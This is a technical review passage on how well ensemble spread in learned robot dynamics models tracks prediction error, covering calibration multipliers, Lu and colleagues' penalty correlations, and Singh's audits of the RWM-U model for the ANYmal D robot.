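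A possible explanation is that the recalibrator also moves the centre of the predictions. Suppose it maps a probability of 0.65 to 0.5, so the old 65 per cent quantile becomes the new median. In the earlier example, with a mean of 1.01 and a spread of 0.027, this raises the median by about 0.01 radians per second, or 0.6 degrees per second. An error of half a degree per second at every step put the cart's pole off by about 12 degrees after one second, so removing a small consistent error could improve the plan a great deal.

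A plot of one-step predictions for the cart fits this explanation. Malik and colleagues report that the recalibrated model was more accurate as well as better calibrated, especially in early attempts, and that its uncertainty bounds were tighter. Changing the width of the bounds alone could not make the predictions more accurate. But each planner trained on the data it had collected, so an early advantage could have led to better data and a better model later.

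The tighter bounds also matter for H-UCRL, because narrower intervals make containment less likely unless the predictions also improve.

Correcting only the widths of the forecasts in one experiment, and only their centres in another, would show which correction helps the planner. Running both experiments on the same fixed data before the planners collect their own would separate the effect of better forecasts from the effect of better exploration.

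Rewards also depend on how the model ranks actions, as Malik and colleagues acknowledge. If one push would earn 10 and another 6, a model that predicts 5 and 3 still leads to the better choice. So neither a high reward nor one that stays the same after recalibration is evidence that the model's original intervals were calibrated.

### Choosing the multiplier by its reward

An engineer can also tune the strength of the uncertainty term to increase reward, as Sukhija and colleagues did in 2025 with SOMBRL's bonus weight λ. This is a sensible way to get a good controller, but the resulting weight does not estimate the size of the model's errors.

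The β that gives calibrated intervals can easily differ from the β that gives the most reward. Suppose calibrating on held-out errors gives β = 3.4, as in the earlier conformal example, but at that width H-UCRL plans for the pendulum to rise with hardly any pushing. An engineer who tunes β for reward might settle on 1. The controller would then learn faster, but its intervals would miss the true dynamics more often. Adding a strong action penalty to the task might also change which β gives the most reward, even though the model and its errors are the same at first.

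Tuning by reward is also much easier in a simulator than on a real robot. Trying five values of β on Half-Cheetah, with five random seeds each and 250,000 steps per run, takes 6.25 million steps. Running that many steps on a real robot would cancel most of the data savings that make a learned model attractive. Fitting β to held-out errors needs no extra runs, so there is a practical reason to recalibrate even where it cannot guarantee containment.

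## Direct measurements of dynamics ensembles against model error

A researcher with a simulator or held-out recordings can measure a model's prediction errors directly and compare them with the ensemble's spread. Correlation measures ranking, which is good if the spread tends to be larger where the error is larger. Coverage measures scale, which is right if the spread is about as large as the typical error. Dividing every spread by ten would leave the correlations unchanged but drastically reduce the coverage, so an engineer cannot choose β from a study that reports only correlations.

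### Ranking errors at the states a planner visits

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the uncertainty penalties that different methods subtract from the reward. They computed them all from the outputs of probabilistic ensembles, so they compared formulas rather than networks. They used two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper.

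In one test, the ensemble was trained on one dataset and its errors were measured on other datasets collected by different policies on the same robot. The other test reproduced the states that a planner seeks out.

1. Train policies inside the model for 500 iterations without any penalty.
2. Compare each policy's predicted return with its real return, and keep the five policies that the model overrates most.
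3. Simulate trajectories with these policies in the model, and record each penalty at every step.
4. Load each imagined state and action into the MuJoCo simulator, and compare the true next state with the predicted one.

Step 4 measures the one-step error at imagined states, which is the error that H-UCRL's band or MOPO's penalty has to cover. Recordings alone are not enough to measure it, because they don't show what would actually happen at states reached only in the model's rollouts.

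The table gives Spearman's correlation between each penalty and the squared error. The correlation is 1 if sorting the cases by penalty gives the same order as sorting them by error, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, imagined states | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, imagined states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest noise estimate of any member (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
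| Largest distance between two members' means (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the combined forecast | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

MOReL's penalty is the closest to the spread of a deterministic ensemble because it uses only the members' means. The combined standard deviation also includes the members' noise estimates and ranks errors slightly better than MOReL's penalty.

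MOPO's penalty ranked errors nearly as well as disagreement did, even though it is a noise estimate, which need not rise where data are missing. MuJoCo's dynamics are deterministic, so the predicted variance probably reflects how badly the networks fit, and the networks may fit similar states badly in other datasets too.

On HalfCheetah, the correlation for the combined standard deviation fell from 0.82 to 0.61 at the imagined states. For normally distributed quantities, the penalty would then rank two random transitions correctly 72 per cent of the time instead of 81 per cent. The correlation did not drop like this on Hopper. Lu and colleagues conclude that penalties still need improvement to detect the errors that arise in planning.

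They also found that the penalties follow the model's error more closely than they follow the distance from the training data. A penalty can be low far from the data, which is appropriate if the model generalises well there.

### The robot model that Singh audited

The most detailed measurements of scale are for RWM-U, which Li, Krause and Hutter introduced in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025). RWM-U models ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. The state has 45 numbers, including the body's velocity and each joint's angle, speed and torque. The robot receives new joint commands 50 times a second.

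A shared recurrent trunk reads the last 32 states and commands and feeds five small heads, each of which predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. When training a policy, the released code discards the variances and subtracts the standard deviation of the five means from the reward, so the penalty is the same σ that a deterministic ensemble gives.

Before training anything, Singh rebuilt the model and checked that its outputs, losses and gradients exactly matched those of the released code. The audit covers the released model and several ensembles Singh trained from scratch.

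The data are one file of 10,000 rows, which Singh identified as ten 20-second episodes from a simulator. The robot trots on flat ground throughout and never falls, so the episodes differ mainly in the commanded speed and direction. Singh's main training set has eight episodes, which hold about 0.13 per cent as many transitions as the 6 million reported for training the original model. For long forecasts, Singh cut each episode into two separate trajectories, each with 32 steps of history and 368 steps of forecast, which gives only 20 independent trajectories.

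Singh mainly measures how often the outcome falls within one σ of the ensemble mean, which is 68 per cent of the time for a calibrated normal forecast. With only five members, σ is imprecise, so even an ensemble whose spread was right on average would reach only about 63 per cent. Singh also reports the factor by which σ would have to be multiplied to give 68 per cent coverage, and the ratio of the mean squared error to the squared spread, which should be 1.

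### How well the spread ranked the robot's errors

Over 100-step forecasts, the released model's spread had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its error. This is higher than any figure in the table above, but the test was easier in that the recordings show ordinary trotting, whereas Lu and colleagues looked for policies that exploit the model's mistakes.

Errors grow during a rollout, so even a step counter would rank them to some extent. The spread ranked errors better than a step counter at every horizon of 8 steps or more. It had the same advantage with ensembles that Singh trained, on episodes held out from training.

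The size of the model's own predicted change in state is a stronger baseline, and it also requires no extra computation. On 70 forecasts of 100 steps, the ensemble spread had a linear correlation of 0.68 with the error, against 0.40 for the predicted change. At 368 steps the correlations were 0.61 and 0.47, but 20 trajectories were too few to establish the difference.

About half of the relationship between ensemble spread and model error at 368 steps came from differences between trajectories. Singh found a correlation of 0.42 after removing each trajectory's average and the general growth of error over time. The spread is therefore better at identifying which rollout is going wrong than when it goes wrong.

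### One-step errors are larger than the spread

Even at one step, before any error can accumulate, the spread was too small in every ensemble that Singh measured.

| Ensemble of five | Coverage within one σ | Multiplier needed | Squared error divided by squared spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, heads on a shared trunk | 16% | 6.6 | 174 |
| Retrained, heads on a shared trunk | 36% | 2.6 | 7.6 |
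| Separately trained networks | 50% | not measured | 2.6 |

The last row is the most relevant to an ordinary deterministic ensemble, because its members are complete networks that differ in their starting weights and the order of their data. Their typical error was about 1.6 times the spread (the square root of 2.6), so the spread was too small, but not so small as to be useless. The factor of 174 describes one released model and would be misleading as a general figure for ensembles.

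The released model's spread, σ, must be multiplied by 6.6 to reach 68 per cent coverage, but by about 13 (the square root of 174) to match the root mean squared error. The two multipliers would be equal if the model's errors were normal with a standard deviation proportional to σ. The gap means some errors are much larger, relative to the spread, than the typical one. A β chosen to cover typical errors would therefore fail to cover these larger errors.

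No released file records which data the released model was trained on, so nobody outside the original team knows. Its one-step error was nearly the same on the eight episodes Singh used for training and the two Singh held out, so it could have been trained on all, some or none of them. This may not matter much at one step, because the ratio of error to spread in Singh's retrained ensembles showed no clear difference between seen and unseen episodes. At 100 steps, testing on training data made the spread look better than it was.

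The one-step samples are small. The figures for the released model come from 20 predictions of 45 numbers each, and those for the other ensembles come from trajectories in two held-out episodes. However, the shortfall affected all 45 state dimensions, and the five worst accounted for well under half of it.

### Separate networks and a shared trunk

In the released model, 89 per cent of each member's parameters belong to the shared trunk. Members built this way tend to make the same errors, which reduces the spread. Among the retrained ensembles, separate networks had a one-step spread 1.56 times as large as heads on a shared trunk, with almost the same prediction error. Their better coverage therefore came from more disagreement between members rather than better predictions.

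At 100 steps, the mean error was 10.5 times the spread with a shared trunk and 5.2 times with separate networks. Almost a third of that improvement came from more accurate predictions. The separate networks also had 3.5 times as many parameters in total. When Singh shrank them to match the shared-trunk model's parameter count, the improvement was 1.8-fold, too small a difference to establish with four trajectories.

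*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same kind of robot model but trains each head on its own bootstrap sample. Resampling may make the heads disagree more, but it cannot restore information that the trunk has discarded.

### A loss that removes the predicted noise

Each head also predicts a variance, which Li and colleagues read as evidence that the environment has little randomness. Singh traced the low values to the training loss. The code draws a random sample from the head's predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from the outcome y. Averaged over the random draw, the loss in each dimension is

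(μ − y)² + v,

where v is the predicted variance. This is lowest at v = 0 however noisy the system is. The usual likelihood loss penalises a variance that is too small, but nothing in this loss does.

To rule out the other explanation, Singh trained the same kind of head on artificial data whose noise level varied 25-fold across the inputs. The predicted standard deviation was about 22 times too small and hardly varied. With the likelihood loss, it was close to the right level (median ratio 0.98) but followed the variation in noise only weakly.

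The collapse does not directly affect the penalty, which ignores the variances, but it means that RWM-U's heads behave almost like point predictors. This makes the audit more informative about deterministic ensembles. Singh also trained five separate, properly probabilistic networks for this robot with the likelihood loss, and the spread of their means gave hardly better calibrated intervals around f. One-step coverage rose from 50 to 51 per cent, and coverage over 100 steps rose from 15.3 to 15.5 per cent.

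### Why the spread does not grow during a rollout

Over forecasts of 100 steps, the released model's coverage was only 4.6 per cent, partly because of how the evaluation code runs the ensemble. After each step, the code averages the five predictions and feeds the average back into the shared trunk, so all five heads predict the next step from the same simulated history. Their spread at step 100 therefore reflects how much they disagree about that one step, not how far the forecast may have drifted over the previous 99.

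Suppose five networks modeling the cart overestimate the pole's angular velocity by 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 degrees per second at every step. Their mean is wrong by 0.5 and their spread is 0.22. If the planner feeds back the mean, the forecast is off by 25 degrees per second after 50 steps, but the spread is still 0.22, so the error has grown from about 2 times the spread to more than 100 times.

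If each network instead continues from its own predictions, the five forecasts are off by 10, 20, 25, 30 and 40 degrees per second. Their spread is 11, and the error is again about 2 times the spread. Separate rollouts let the networks' disagreement grow along with the error, but the spread is still too small, as it was after one step.

When Singh ran the released model's heads separately, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6 to 33 per cent. Coverage reached 60 per cent for the separately trained networks on the two held-out episodes. In a similar test that used three networks per ensemble and held out every episode once, coverage was 48 per cent.

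The penalty is meant to reflect the error of the next step from the current imagined state, but these forecasts are compared with a real trajectory that has moved away from the imagined one. Singh points out that low coverage over a long rollout therefore does not show that the penalty fails to measure what it is meant to. Unlike the evaluation code, the code that trains policies follows a single ensemble member in each simulated environment, and Singh did not test that procedure.

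Rollouts can also spread too widely. In their 2026 position paper, Frauenknecht and colleagues trained a probabilistic ensemble on a one-dimensional random walk and simulated it in the standard way, picking a random member at each step. The simulated paths scattered much more widely than the real ones because the members' disagreement entered every step as if it were extra noise. Whether an ensemble looks overconfident or underconfident over many steps therefore depends partly on how the engineer runs it.

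### A different multiplier for each horizon

The released model's spread is too small by a factor that grows with the length of the forecast, so a single penalty weight cannot correct for it at every horizon. Singh therefore fitted a separate multiplier for each horizon on nine of the ten episodes and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every episode. All figures in the table are averages over the steps up to the horizon, and the ranges cover the ten fits.

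| Steps | Multiplier | One-σ coverage before (%) | With the one-step multiplier (%) | With its own multiplier (%) | Two-σ coverage with its own multiplier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3–6.8 | 16.2 | 68.6 | 68.6 | 86.3 |
| 8 | 10.4–12.4 | 10.0 | 50.6 | 68.4 | 85.1 |
| 32 | 16.4–18.8 | 7.0 | 37.1 | 68.3 | 84.5 |
| 100 | 28.9–31.9 | 4.6 | 26.5 | 68.2 | 83.5 |
| 368 | 40.3–43.0 | 3.6 | 21.2 | 68.2 | 83.6 |

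The separate multipliers restored one-σ coverage at every horizon. Two-σ coverage stayed well below the 95 per cent expected of a normal distribution, because large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. Reaching 95 per cent coverage would require fitting a multiplier for that level instead of doubling the one for 68 per cent. Estimating it takes more data because it depends on rarer errors.

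The released model may have trained on all ten episodes, so these results could be too favourable. Singh repeated the exercise with retrained ensembles and episodes that neither the networks nor the multipliers had seen. Pooled coverage over 100 steps was 67 per cent, close to the target, but only 72 of the 180 combinations of multiplier, test data and horizon came within ten percentage points of it. Intervals that were too wide in some cases offset intervals that were too narrow in others, which average calibration allows.

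Multipliers fitted to one model also failed on another, moving coverage by clearly more than ten percentage points in 52 of 72 comparisons. A controller that retrains its dynamics model after every round of data collection would probably need to refit the multipliers each time.

This may matter less for a penalty than one would expect from the coverage figures. In a further test, Singh found that correcting the spread separately at each horizon did not change the order of the total penalties.

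### Prediction error and the policies that result

The first audit trained no policies, so it could not measure how much a badly scaled penalty harms their performance. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, then trained policies inside 33 versions of the model and tested them in a hand-built MuJoCo simulation of the robot.

Policies learned to walk only in the released model, its two most lightly compressed copies, and copies that Singh fine-tuned very briefly on data from the MuJoCo simulation. Every model that Singh trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still, although one of these models predicted the test simulation more accurately at one step than the released model did. All 18 fine-tuned copies predicted better than the released model at one and eight steps, yet 13 of them produced policies that failed.

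Of the ensembles in the first audit, the released model had by far the worst-scaled spread, yet it was the only one in which policies learned to walk. This shows that bad calibration need not prevent a useful policy, and that neither small one-step errors nor a better-scaled spread is enough to produce one. It does not show that miscalibration helps, because the released model probably had much more training data.

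Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found a closer link between error and performance. Across five sizes of TD-MPC2, a released model for simulated control, the return on a running task fell as the model's error in predicting the effects of actions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.90. The error in predicted reward was small and nearly the same for all five. This evidence is suggestive at most, because it covers one task and five models from a single training recipe. It does support measuring error in the predicted state directly, since an engineer who checked only the predicted rewards would have missed the problem.

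### Where other measurements agree and disagree

Some measurements are more favourable to ensembles. In 2024, Frauenknecht and colleagues trained a probabilistic ensemble on a spiral of pendulum states and mapped its disagreement and true error across the state space. The error was low near the spiral and higher away from it, and the disagreement showed a similar pattern.

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, made a more systematic check on a cart with a pole. Their method classes predictions from an ensemble of seven probabilistic networks as trustworthy only where an uncertainty measure falls below a threshold. They tested the models from the first five rounds of one training run, comparing the ensemble's mean prediction with the simulator on two grids of 81 by 81 states, with 32 actions at each state, or about 420,000 predictions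 per model. Every prediction classed as trustworthy had an error below 0.01, but the method also excluded many accurate predictions.

This is closer to a test of containment than any test on recorded data, because the grid includes states regardless of how often the controller visits them. But it tests a threshold rather than the width of an interval. Each grid also holds two of the four state dimensions at zero, and neither includes a pole more than about 24 degrees from upright. An error of 0.01 is not negligible. If it were all in the pole's angular velocity, it would be about 0.6 degrees per second at each step, slightly more than the error that put the pole off by 12 degrees after a second in the first cart example.

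Results are less favourable for models that compress camera images into an internal state. Vakalis found that in DreamerV3, a model of this kind, ensemble disagreement ranked errors reliably near the training data but less reliably further away. Combining disagreement with a measure of how close a state was to the training data made the ranking worse in both tests on new environments, while disagreement alone remained informative. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that distance from the data is not the same as error.

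*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) is more critical. It compares its own uncertainty measure with 17 existing ones on four kinds of world model, and reports that the existing measures indicate low uncertainty for exactly what the model has never experienced. When the environment changed or a simulated rollout drifted, they barely changed or moved in the wrong direction. The comparison may favor the paper's own measure, which is proposed as a replacement. Still, an ensemble's uncertainty estimate wouldn't necessarily rise after a change such as a worn motor in the cart, because the state and action inputs look the same as before.

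These studies disagree less than they seem to. Eisele and colleagues started with 30,000 transitions, collected using deliberately varied actions, from a system with four state dimensions and one action dimension. That leaves few places where all the networks can be wrong together. The failures come from larger systems or from situations unlike the training data, where shared errors are more likely.

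### Measuring error inside the learning algorithm

Some recent systems use measured errors for decisions that depend on the size of the error and keep the ensemble for ranking. Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Calibration-Risk Routing for Controlled World-Model Adaptation*, start with a simulator that differs from the target system, for example in its gravity. They fit two models to 10,000 transitions from the target. One corrects the simulator's predictions, and the other learns the target's dynamics from scratch.

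They hold 1,000 of the transitions out of this initial fitting, use them to choose between the models, and then add them to the data for later refitting. They compare the models by root mean squared one-step error, with each dimension divided by its standard deviation in the training data. The ensemble's spread is not used in this choice, but it later serves as an input to a network that learns from actual errors how much weight to give each simulated transition. Zhang and colleagues describe that weight as a ranking signal, not a calibrated probability.

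The error check selected the model learned from scratch in every run on two of the three robots and the corrected simulator in every run on the third. On one robot, the selected model gave a clearly higher return than the rejected one. On the other two, the difference was too uncertain to tell which model gave the higher return.

A one-step check suits this system because it simulates only one step at a time, but it would be a poor guide for RWM-U, which simulates 100 steps. In Singh's second audit, for example, models trained only on one-step predictions were more accurate at one step but had 2.6 times the error after two seconds.

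*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* stops a simulated rollout once the variance between the heads passes a threshold. For ANYmal D, the threshold rises from 0.081 when anchored at step 2 to 0.133 when anchored at step 8. For such a cutoff, σ need not equal the error, but the same spread must correspond to roughly the same error in different states. An engineer can check this on held-out predictions grouped by spread, as in Levi and colleagues' score.
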